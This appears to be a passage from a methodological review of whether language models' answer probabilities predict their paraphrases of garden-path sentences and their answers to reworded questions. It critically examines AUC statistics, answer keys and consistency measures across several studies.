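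The other 24 sets use verbs that are complete without an object, such as "washed" (the boy washed himself) or "rolled" (the ball rolled). The paper calls this group "reflexive", after verbs like "washed". These sets have only a garden-path version and a reordered version, so the total is 45 × 4 + 24 × 2 = 228 sentences in six conditions.

Native English speakers read one sentence each, word by word, and had five seconds to answer one question about it. Ten people answered each question. They correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37.0% of questions about the tempting misreading.

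The models answered the same questions after a few worked examples, none of which contained a garden-path sentence. For each model, the researchers averaged the probability of the correct answer over the eight prompts described earlier. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1 models, the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families in base and instruction-tuned versions, and snapshots of two OLMo models taken during training. The table compares people with two of the models:

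| Condition | Sentences | People: correct answers | GPT-4: probability of "no" | Gemma-2-9B: probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible object, garden path | 45 | 13% | 0.087 | 0.149 |
| Plausible object, reordered | 45 | 20% | 0.157 | 0.224 |
| Implausible object, garden path | 45 | 48% | 0.620 | 0.364 |
| Implausible object, reordered | 45 | 56% | 0.827 | 0.550 |
| Reflexive verb, garden path | 24 | 30% | 0.223 | 0.203 |
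| Reflexive verb, reordered | 24 | 64% | 0.825 | 0.462 |

Plausibility has a larger effect than word order. Among sentences with the same garden-path structure, GPT-4 gave "no" about seven times as much probability when the object was implausible as when it was plausible. Reordering the plausible sentences raised people's accuracy by only about 6 points, just short of statistical significance. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78% over all six conditions.

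### The paraphrasing task

The researchers then asked every model except OLMo to split each sentence into two that "convey the exact same situation". The prompt included four examples, one of which split "The dog ran in the courtyard, and the man fell" at the comma. A model that has kept the first reading of the deer sentence would write "The man hunted the deer" instead of "The man hunted."

A program checked whether each paraphrase had two sentences and whether "hunted" appeared in only one of them, to see if the model had followed the instructions. To test comprehension, it also checked that "deer" was not in the sentence with "hunted". The researchers excluded Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which scored below 90% on the first two checks, leaving roughly 30 models.

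Every model paraphrased garden-path sentences less accurately than reordered ones. Almost all models paraphrased reordered sentences correctly more than 90% of the time in every condition. Among garden-path sentences, accuracy was highest when the object was implausible. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that a sentence like "The man hunted the child" is too unusual for a model to generate. If so, some of these paraphrases are correct because the wrong version is improbable as text, and the model may not have parsed the structure any better.

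The third check can also mislabel a paraphrase. "The man hunted it. The deer ran into the woods" contains the misreading but passes, because the word "deer" is missing from the first sentence. A model that copies the original sentence fails, although copying doesn't reveal which reading it had. A model could stay in the study with up to 10% of its outputs (about 23 of 228) breaking the instructions, and the paper doesn't explain how the AUC treats those outputs. It also reports no comparison of the program's labels with human judgements, so the effect of labelling errors on the AUC is unknown.

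### How strong the prediction is

Amouyal and colleagues computed one AUC for each model. The AUCs ranged from 0.595 to 0.774 and averaged 0.696. All were above 0.5, and the researchers concluded that the answer probability "can strongly predict" whether the paraphrase will be accurate. They also reported that instruction tuning and model size had little effect.

"Strongly" overstates this result. An AUC of 0.696 means that only about 7 in 10 pairs are in order. If a model failed on 50 of the 228 sentences and its scores followed the two bell curves described in the previous section, a cut-off halfway between their averages would flag 96 sentences as doubtful, of which 32 would be failures and 64 would be correct paraphrases. The failure rate would be 33% among flagged sentences and 14% among the rest. The flags would help in deciding which paraphrases to check first, but most would be false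 alarms.

The figure of 50 failures is an assumption. The appendices list the sentences, example prompts and each model's average answer probability in each condition, but not how many paraphrases failed. With 50 failures, the standard error of an AUC of 0.696 is 0.039, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.77. With only 20 failures, it would run from about 0.59 to 0.80. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the sentences come in groups of up to four that share most of their words. The paper also does not specify whether the AUC covers all 228 sentences or only the 114 garden-path ones. If it covers only the garden-path sentences, 50 failures would give an interval of 0.60 to 0.79.

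Much of the spread between models could therefore be chance. If 30 models all had a true AUC of 0.696, with independent errors of 0.039, their measured values would typically span about 0.16. The actual span is 0.18. The models all paraphrased the same sentences, so part of their error is probably shared, which would reduce the span that chance produces. Some of the differences may therefore be real, but a ranking of the models by these AUCs would be unreliable. The same uncertainty applies to the finding on tuning and size, for which the paper gives no figures. A difference of 0.05 between one base model and its instruction-tuned version would be hard to detect.

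The average AUC across models is more reliable than the AUC for any one model. If the probabilities were unrelated to the paraphrases, an AUC above 0.5 in every model would be unlikely, even with some shared error. It is harder to explain why the two are related.

### Differences between conditions

Amouyal and colleagues describe their AUC as an item-level analysis, but they report only one value per model, not one for each condition. Pooling the conditions can produce a high AUC even if the probability contains no information about individual sentences within a condition, as the previous section's example of an easy and a hard condition showed.

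GPT-4's answer probabilities show that this could happen with the study's sentences. Suppose every sentence had exactly the average probability of its condition, given in the table above. Suppose also that GPT-4 correctly paraphrased 95% of the reordered sentences, 80% of the garden-path sentences with implausible objects, 60% of those with reflexive verbs and 40% of those with plausible objects. These accuracies are invented, but they fit the pattern that the paper describes. Under these assumptions, the AUC would be about 0.74 over all 228 sentences and 0.70 over the garden-path sentences alone. Differences between conditions could therefore account for an AUC as large as the one the researchers found.

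They don't have to be the explanation, however, and pooling can also lower an AUC. The reordered sentences with plausible objects have low answer probabilities, 0.157 on average for GPT-4, yet almost all models paraphrase more than 90% of them correctly. Many of these successes have lower answer probabilities than failures in other conditions. These mismatches lower the pooled AUC, so the AUC within conditions could be above or below 0.696.

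Pooling is legitimate for showing that models find the same constructions hard in both tasks, because the differences between constructions should agree across the tasks. The researchers introduced the paraphrasing task mainly for this purpose, to validate their results from the questions. But someone who wants to know which of two plausible garden-path sentences a model will misparaphrase needs the AUC within that condition.

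The researchers drew a similar distinction when they compared models with people, computing one correlation over the six condition averages and another over all sentences. Larger models matched people better over all sentences but hardly better over the condition averages, so the researchers inferred that larger models better capture differences in difficulty within conditions. That comparison concerns people's answers, so it doesn't show whether a model's probabilities predict its own paraphrases within a condition.

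The missing AUCs might be computable from the released data, but a single condition is small. With 18 successes and 27 failures, the AUC of an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.09, so one model could reach 0.65 by chance. A better estimate would compare successes with failures only within the same condition, then combine the results across conditions. Reordered sentences would add little to this estimate because so few of their paraphrases fail.

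### What "no" measures

The answer key creates a different problem. The accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "not necessarily", as Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge, because he may well have been hunting it. But the prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", and they scored "No" as correct, as earlier researchers had. This affects all 180 sentences with optionally transitive verbs. For the 48 sentences in the reflexive conditions, they consider "No" accurate, because "the boy washed" means that he washed himself.

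A reader can answer "yes" without having misread the sentence. Most people who are told that a man was hunting while a deer ran into the woods would guess that he was hunting the deer. The reordered sentences support this explanation, since they contain no garden path, yet people gave the keyed answer, "no," only 20% of the time when the object was plausible. A model that makes the same guess will assign "no" a low probability but can still split the sentence correctly. The probability of "no" depends partly on how the model parsed the sentence and partly on how readily it guesses what is likely. Only the parse should affect the paraphrase, so the guessing probably weakens the relation between the two tasks within a condition.

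The key also makes high values hard to interpret. When the right answer is "not necessarily", a probability near 0.5 might be better than 0.95, but every increase counts as an improvement under the AUC. The reflexive conditions avoid this problem and would give a cleaner test, although they contain few sentences.

Even a clearly wrong "yes" doesn't show what caused the error. Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, distinguish several possible causes in human readers. A reader may build two partial structures that don't fit together, work out the correct structure but fail to discard the first interpretation, or form no coherent reading and guess from the words. They ran four experiments on Czech garden-path sentences, some with yes-or-no questions and some with open-ended ones. Most readers arrived at a coherent reading that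 matched the sentence, but some held several local interpretations at once or reached no coherent reading.

Some errors may also come from the general difficulty of a sentence. The review *Good enough processing* describes an experiment in which garden-path sentences led to more wrong answers, even to questions about misinterpretations unrelated to any possible parse. The experimenter concluded that such sentences are hard to parse. The reviewer instead took the result as evidence that readers of complex sentences accept several interpretations, including ungrammatical ones. If models behave similarly, a hard sentence could lead to both a wrong answer and a wrong paraphrase without the two sharing a specific misreading.

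Some models do much better on the plausible garden-path sentences when they reason at length, even when scored against the disputed answer key. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested newer models on the same 45 sentences. GPT-5 chose the keyed answer 32% of the time at low reasoning effort and 87% at high effort, and OpenAI's o3 rose from 49% to 70%. But reasoning lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by 27 percentage points. The follow-up has no paraphrasing task, so it doesn't show whether the AUC would hold for these models.

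### Evidence from pictures

As another check, Amouyal and colleagues gave their sentences to DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that turns text into images, and sorted the pictures by hand. For the deer sentence, a correct picture shows a man hunting and a deer running, without the man hunting the deer. A picture in which he hunts the running deer counts as a partial misunderstanding.

| Condition | Garden path: correct / partly wrong | Reordered: correct / partly wrong |
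|---|---|---|
| Plausible object | 7% / 80% | 13% / 76% |
| Implausible object | 38% / 40% | 62% / 18% |
| Reflexive verb | 13% / 75% | 54% / 21% |

The pattern resembles the one for the questions. The images are worst for sentences with plausible objects, and reordering improves them most when the verb is reflexive. Here too, most reordered sentences with plausible objects produce the supposed misreading, which suggests that the model often fills in a likely object without being misled by the word order. A picture also has to show the hunter hunting something, and the deer is the obvious choice.

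The images support the claim that the same constructions are hard in different tasks. They can't show that a model's answer probability predicts its own later output, because DALL-E 3 didn't answer the questions. The researchers also tried three other image models, but the pictures were too poor to draw any conclusions from.

### How people paraphrase the same kind of sentence

Psychologists had used paraphrasing on garden-path sentences long before, because of doubts about yes-or-no questions. In experiments published in 2001, Kiel Christianson and colleagues found that people answered "yes" to questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" close to 60% of the time. Critics objected that the question might suggest the wrong reading to people who had not settled on one.

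In *Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences*, Patson, Darowski and colleagues (2009) had 50 students paraphrase sentences instead of answering questions about them. The students read 24 of Christianson's garden-path sentences, mixed with 72 others, and typed each paraphrase after the sentence had disappeared. Half of the garden-path sentences had a comma after the first verb to remove the ambiguity, as in "While the man hunted, the deer ran through the woods". Two assistants sorted the paraphrases without knowing which version a student had seen, and they agreed closely.

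Without the comma, 72% of the paraphrases were partly wrong in the expected way and 21% were fully correct. An example of the expected error is paraphrasing "While Anna bathed the baby spit up on the bed" as "Anna bathed the baby and it spit up on the bed". With the comma, 29% were partly wrong and 62% were correct. So the misreading appears even when no question suggests it, which supports using both tasks to study it.

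The comma helped less with verbs like "hunted". With the comma, 38% of paraphrases still gave these verbs the wrong object, compared with 19% for reflexive verbs. Without it, the verb types differed little (69% and 74%). This fits the idea that readers supply a likely object when the sentence leaves the object open, even when the punctuation rules out the garden-path reading.

Patson and colleagues scored paraphrases more carefully than the automatic check used for the language models. They set aside paraphrases that repeated the original structure or contained an ambiguous pronoun, as in "Anna bathed the baby and she spit up on the bed". However, their results describe groups of sentences, and the students didn't also answer yes-or-no questions, so the experiment can't show whether a person's answer predicts that person's paraphrase. The human evidence supports a link between the tasks at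 the level of constructions, where the evidence from language models is also strongest.

### Abandoned readings in later text

A paraphrase restates the sentence that the question was about. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, October 2026) examined whether a misreading also affects what a model writes next, in a sentence about something else. Ding tested 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters and used 22 of them in most of the experiments. The main set of 93 garden-path sentences included 69 from the study by Amouyal and colleagues.

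After a garden-path sentence, the model received a new fragment such as "While the nurse washed". Ding compared the probabilities of two continuations that differ only in where the comma falls. The baby is the object of "washed" in "While the nurse washed the baby," but starts a new clause in "While the nurse washed, the baby". If the abandoned reading of the deer sentence persists, the model should assign the first continuation a higher probability relative to the second.

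A garden-path sentence also differs from ordinary ones in its missing comma and its choice of verb, either of which might affect the continuation. Ding therefore used four versions of the first sentence:

| Version | First sentence |
|---|---|
| G | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| C | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| N | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
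| M | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

The effect of the abandoned reading is (G − N) − (C − M), where each letter stands for the log-odds of the object continuation after that version. Each bracket compares two sentences with the same punctuation. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of the verb itself and leaves the effect that requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object.

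This effect was positive in all 22 models and statistically distinguishable from zero in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats (natural-log units), which roughly doubles the odds of the object continuation. The abandoned reading had 76% as much effect as a sentence in which the deer really was the object. On 48 sentences that Ding had held back until the method was finalized, the median effect was only 0.36 nats. The effect also appeared when 12 models wrote freely, raising the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5.0 percentage points.

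Ding tested whether the models had only learned from the first sentence that its writer leaves out commas, by replacing "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object. The difference between the two versions was still 0.47 nats, about two thirds of the original effect, so most of the effect depends on a noun that could have been the object.

A measure closer to comprehension gave a different result. Ding measured the model's surprisal at "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", which should be high if the model has parsed "the baby" as the object of "washed". The effect of the earlier garden path on this surprisal averaged only 0.05 nats, and it was reliably positive in five models and reliably negative in four. Ding attributes this to an opposing effect: the first sentence also primes the model for its correct structure, in which a new clause begins without a comma, and this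 makes the next garden path easier. This adaptation tended to be stronger when "ran" was more surprising in the first sentence. It affects mainly the comprehension measure, while the abandoned reading has the larger effect on the production measure.

To locate the two effects, Ding replaced parts of the models' internal record of the first sentence. Replacing the record of "the deer" with the one from the version with a comma left 37% of the abandoned reading's effect on production, averaged over nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the record of "ran into the woods" left the average effect intact. A model computes its record of "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and it still uses that record for later text after processing the correction.

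Ding also asked the models yes-or-no questions about the garden-path sentences, using items from Christianson's experiments. The models often answered "yes", as people do. But the sentences that produced the most misreading in the answers weren't those with the largest effect on later text. In the ten models that handled the control questions correctly, the correlation between the two effects across items ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Unreliable measurements can't easily explain this, because the two measures had split-half reliabilities from 0.77 to 0.98.

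This limits how far the paraphrasing result generalises. A model's answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" may help predict how it paraphrases the original sentence, since both tasks require it to decide what happened to the deer. But such answers don't show which sentences' abandoned readings will most influence what the model writes about the nurse and the baby. Ding concludes that question answering and the effect on later text measure different properties of a model, even though both begin with the same misreading.

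## Does the probability predict the answer to a reworded question?

Researchers use "paraphrasing" for two tasks. In the garden-path study, the model itself restates a sentence. In the studies below, a person or another model rewords a question, and the model being tested answers the new version. The answer key stays the same, so grading is easier than for a free paraphrase. But if the rewording changes the question's meaning, a different answer may not be a mistake.

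Researchers also differ in which part of the prompt they reword. Some change only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Others reword the question itself or the answer options. A probability that predicts well when the instruction is reworded might predict badly when the question is reworded.

### Three outcomes to predict

The probability from the original wording could predict whether the model gives the same answer to a reworded question, whether it gives the correct answer, or whether it is correct on every rewording in a set. These outcomes come apart in three invented questions with five rewordings each:

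| Question | Chosen-answer probability | Correct-answer probability | Same answer again | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.97 | 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Right but unsure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

On the second question, the model gives the same wrong answer to every rewording. Its chosen-answer probability of 0.97 rightly suggests that the answer won't change, but only the correct-answer probability shows that it will be wrong. On the third question, the model would probably pass a test with one rewording, but it fails a test that requires correct answers to all five.

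We can expect some relation because it takes a larger shift to change a more confident answer. With two options, the model is right when the log-odds of the correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), are above zero. Suppose each rewording shifts the log-odds by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.6 on the original question, the model gets a rewording wrong 34% of the time. If it had a probability of 0.9, the model does so only 1.4% of the time. If the shifts are independent, the chance of getting all five rewordings right is 12% at 0.6 and 93% at 0.9.

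Larger shifts weaken the prediction. When their standard deviation is 3, the two error rates are 45% and 23%. So the original probability is useful only if rewording a question changes the log-odds less than they vary between questions.

### Confidence and sensitivity to wording

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of relation on individual questions. They wrote 12 prompt templates for each of four datasets. The templates varied the instruction, for example by giving the model a role or adding an emotional appeal, but kept the question the same.

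A question's sensitivity score is the share of pairs of prompts in which the model is right under one and wrong under the other. If the model is right under k of the 12 prompts, the score is k(12 − k)/66. The score is 0.17 with 11 right answers, 0.41 with nine, and 0.55, the maximum, with six. It is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong.

Three chat models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were tested on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options. Confidence was the probability of the chosen answer, averaged over the 12 prompts. In all three models, average confidence was highest on the questions with the lowest values of this sensitivity score, and lower on questions with higher values.

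This relation holds between groups of questions within a test, so it is closer to an item-level result than a comparison of whole tests is. But the confidence and the sensitivity come from the same 12 prompts, so the relation isn't a forecast. If a model switches answers between prompts, two options probably had similar probabilities on some of them, which lowers the average confidence. A forecast would use the probability from one prompt to predict the answers to the others. Zhuo and colleagues report average confidence for each level of sensitivity but no AUC, so we don't know how strong the relation is for single questions.

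A model that is less sensitive to the prompt isn't necessarily better. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-70B solved 71% on average with a sensitivity of 0.07, while GPT-4o solved 80% with a sensitivity of 0.15. Llama tended to fail the same hard problems under every prompt, whereas GPT-4o often solved such problems under some prompts but not others.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested many more changes to the prompt. They ran nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. They gave each model every example in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples, the randomness of the output and the amount of added noise. A model counted as consistent on an example only if all 24 answers agreed.

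Across the combinations of model and dataset, average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Each extra point of performance was associated with 1.05 more points of consistency. The researchers concluded that consistency comes mainly from competence at the task and much less from a model's general tendency to be consistent. There were exceptions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by one point in performance, but one was consistent on 78% of examples and the other on 56%.

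Part of this relation is unavoidable, since a model that is always right is always consistent. But on IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, the models were more consistent than they would have been if their errors had fallen at random across examples and configurations. They were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of examples, while random errors would have left them consistent on only 33% to 54%. The errors therefore cluster on certain examples, which is necessary for any score to predict which questions a model will get wrong after rewording.

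However, the 92.4% is a relation between averages. It can be used to predict that a model will be steadier on film reviews than on graduate-level science, but not which reviews will get unstable answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also didn't use answer probabilities, so their study can't show whether the probability identifies the unstable examples.

### How much answers change

Rewording questions often changes many of a model's individual answers but has little effect on its average accuracy. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them (*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*). The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly.

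*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked how models' answers to individual questions changed across rewordings. Thirteen models wrote free-form answers to questions from two factual tests and two mathematical ones. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings and checked that each asked for the same information. A second program checked that the original and the rewording implied each other. The models answered without random sampling, so the changes in their answers came from the wording.

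The table shows results for four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. "Mixed results" is the share of questions whose answers received different labels under different wordings.

| Model | Correct, original wording | Average over all wordings | Mixed results | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% | 79–85% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16.5% | 78–84% |
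| Llama-3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 34.0% | 44–66% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 47.6% | 15–52% |

The ranges in the last column follow from the other figures. The upper limit excludes questions with mixed results, because the model got at least one wording of each wrong. The lower limit subtracts all of these questions from the accuracy on the original wording, assuming that the model answered each of them correctly in that wording. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 94% on one wording to at most 85% when it must answer every wording correctly. Faghih and colleagues always found that accuracy was lowest when every wording had to be answered correctly, higher on a single wording, and highest when one correct answer among the wordings was enough.

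Gains on some questions can fully offset losses on others, leaving accuracy unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B was as accurate on the original wording as in a majority vote over all wordings, but the label from the original wording differed from the majority label on 23% of questions.

Some of these changes are weak evidence about correctness. For the factual tests, the researchers labelled answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a hard set of short factual questions, Qwen-3 1.7B had mixed results on 47% of questions but answered only 1.1% correctly in their original wording. Most of its changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted.

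Faulty rewordings may explain another part of the loss. Rewordings that accidentally changed the problem would lower every model's score, and on GSM8K all 13 models, strong and weak, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average. People checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset, so the rest could account for a few points of the loss. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judge models didn't change their conclusions.

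The strongest models of late 2026 are also less reliable across variants than on single questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions arranged in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

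This drop is about as large as chance would produce if four answers decide the result for each family. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The results therefore show that near-perfect accuracy on one try doesn't guarantee reliability, but they don't isolate the effect of rewording.

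### Rewording the answer options

The wording of an answer also affects its probability. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about Addison, who practises for months before signing up for a driving test. The question is how one would describe Addison, and the options are "excited", "careless" and "devoted". The correct answer, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04. When the researchers replaced it with "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94. "Dedication" got 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11.

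These four figures add up to more than 1, so they can't be shares of a single distribution. Each presumably comes from a separate comparison with the wrong options. If so, changing "devoted" to "dedicated" shifts the log-odds by almost 6, twice the standard deviation in the harsher of the two scenarios above. An evaluator who used "devoted" would conclude that the model had misunderstood Addison, even though the same model looks almost certain of the right answer with "dedicated".

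Jiang and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the problem, and the typical effect was much smaller. They tried to correct for wording by translating each option into German and back in several ways and adding up the probabilities of the resulting versions. This lowered the calibration error from 0.057 to 0.051 on their main multiple-choice tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder set, but hardly changed accuracy.

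Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how rewording the answer options affects accuracy. They scored each option by the probability of its full text, then had another model write up to five alternative phrasings and kept the most probable one. When they reworded only the correct answer, accuracy on school science questions rose by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. (In their introduction, they report a smaller gain of 5 to 8 points.) When they reworded only the wrong answers, accuracy fell by 12% to 13%.

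Keeping the best of several phrasings can only raise an option's score, so the direction of these changes was certain in advance. Their size is more informative, because it shows how many questions are close enough for a synonym to decide. When every option got its best phrasing, the two effects largely cancelled out. The 1-billion-parameter English model scored 70.5% instead of 72.3% on easy science questions, and 34.4% instead of 33.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

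To separate wording from knowledge, the researchers trained two English models of this size, one on ordinary English text and the other on the same documents translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, the second model scored 4.4 points lower than the first under standard scoring, but 1.3 points higher with the best phrasing for each option. On the easy science questions, it trailed by 2.3 points under standard scoring and by 0.1 with the best phrasing. Since both models were trained on the same content, most of the original difference came from the phrasing in their training text. Janeiro and colleagues found similar sensitivity to phrasing in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

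If a researcher rewords the question but keeps the options, a familiar phrase such as "streak test" has the same advantage in full-text answer probability both times. The first probability may then predict the second result partly because the answer's wording hasn't changed. Rewording the options too would remove this advantage and probably lower the AUC.

### Whether confidence scores stay the same

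A model might keep its answer under rewording while its confidence changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, examined ten confidence scores for 11 models on four sets of open-ended questions. They defined three measures, each based on how far the score moves on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score when the instruction changes and the answer keeps its meaning.
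- Stability is the same calculation for several sampled answers to one prompt that mean the same thing.
- Sensitivity is how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

The table gives results for four of the scores, averaged over all models. In each cell, the first figure is for SciQ, a set of science questions, and the second is for PopQA, a set of factual questions. The AUC is for answers to the original questions, not the reworded ones.

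| Score | AUC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer text | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Score from attention patterns | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.05 |

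The probability of the answer text typically moved by about 0.05 or 0.06 when the instruction changed. How much this matters depends on how widely the scores differ between questions. If most of them lie between 0.85 and 0.95, a shift of that size can reorder many questions. A score can also be steady simply because it hardly varies at all, and the steadiest scores in the table were the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

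Xia and colleagues' robustness test was also mild. They kept the question fixed and counted only the prompts under which the answer kept its meaning. This separates changes in confidence from changes in the answer, as they intended, but it leaves out the cases in which rewording the prompt changed the answer, where confidence may well have changed most.

A simulation in the same study shows that a confidence score can predict correctness without reflecting the particular answer. The researchers gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a difficulty, drew ten right or wrong answers according to that difficulty, and used the chance of success as the confidence score. This score was the same for all ten answers to a question, so its sensitivity was 0, yet its AUC was 0.83. If a reworded question is about as difficult as the original, such a score would predict success on both equally well. A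 high AUC across rewordings could therefore come from the difficulty of the questions alone.

Probabilities can also shift when accuracy barely changes. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven models what kind of causal claim a scientific sentence made, using original and reworded sentences. No model's accuracy differed by more than 1.3 percentage points between the two versions. But in the Pythia and Dolly models, the distribution of probability over the options changed significantly, and the Pythia models were less certain about the reworded sentences. This is weak evidence about how useful the probabilities are for prediction, because most of the models were close to guessing, and with more than 18,000 sentences even a small shift would be statistically significant.

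### The missing AUC

None of these studies reports an AUC for using the model's probability on the original wording to predict whether it answers a reworded question correctly. They show that confident answers tend to change less and that errors cluster on certain questions. Both findings make an AUC above 0.5 likely, but they don't show how high it would be.

A high AUC could still be unimpressive, because whether the model answered the original wording correctly is already a good predictor. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was right on 76.3% of questions in their original wording and on 75.1% by majority vote over all wordings. The original and majority answers differed on 9.1% of questions. Even if one of the two answers was correct in every such case, the model was right on the original wording for about 95% of the questions with a correct majority answer and only 21% of the others. Correctness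 on the original wording therefore predicts correctness of the majority answer with an AUC of at least 0.5 + ½ × (0.95 − 0.21) = 0.87. The AUC for one new rewording would probably be lower, since the original answer counts toward the majority vote and a single answer varies more than a majority does.

An answer probability could have an AUC of 0.87 on this test, well above the 0.696 average in the garden-path study, and still add no information beyond whether the first answer was right. Researchers could use the rewordings by Faghih and colleagues for a stricter test, limited to questions that a model first answered correctly, if they also recorded the open models' answer probabilities.

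## Does the probability carry over to other answer formats and later behaviour?

Anyone who uses an answer probability to predict success on a second task relies on an argument with three premises:

- Both tasks draw on the same ability. To answer the question about the deer and to split the sentence, a model has to work out who did what.
- The probability measures that ability.
- Success on the second task depends mainly on that ability.

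If all three are true, the model should succeed more often on items with higher probabilities. In practice each is true only to a degree, and the losses multiply. Suppose the probability has a correlation of 0.8 with the ability behind the answer, this ability has a correlation of 0.8 with the one behind the paraphrase, and that one has a correlation of 0.8 with how well the paraphrase turns out. If all other influences are unrelated to each other, the probability and the quality of the paraphrase have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. For normally distributed scores and a model that succeeds on half of the items, a correlation of r corresponds to this AUC:

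AUC = ½ + (2/π) × arcsin(r / √2)

A correlation of 0.51 gives an AUC of 0.74. The average AUC of 0.696 in the garden-path study would correspond to a correlation of about 0.43. Three links in the argument with correlations of about 0.75 each would produce that correlation, but so would two perfect links and one of 0.43, so we can't tell from the AUC alone where the argument is weak.

A score on one task can also predict a score on another because something other than a shared ability affects both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of many language models on many tests. In standard statistical models of such results, the main factor behind the scores appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Scores on two tests can therefore correlate across language models only because larger models do better on both. Comparing items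 within one language model removes the effect of model size, but some items may be harder than others in every task, which could also make the scores correlate.

### Direct probabilities and prompted judgements

The probability a model gives an answer depends on how it handles the question as well as on what it has learned. Hu and Levy (2023) separated these two influences in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Researchers can directly read the probabilities a model gives to "is" and "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". They can also quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and read the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" as answers. A model that performed the prompted task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

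Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Flan-T5 and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on tasks ranging from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. The direct method nearly always gave the best results. For each item, they also measured how strongly the model preferred one option under each method. These preferences correlated strongly between methods for some combinations of task and prompt, but the correlation weakened as the task or prompt became less like plain next-word prediction.

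They suggested that the directly measured probabilities reflect a model's competence and its answers to prompts reflect its performance. Linguists use these terms to distinguish what speakers know from what they do on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models, arguing that extra time and resources can't help them recover from an error. That argument is weaker now that models can reason before answering, as GPT-5's gains on the garden-path sentences showed.

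In the garden-path study, the probability of "no" is a prompted measure, because the model has to interpret a question about the sentence. A direct measure would compare the probability of the text "The man hunted the deer" after the garden-path sentence with its probability after the version with a comma.

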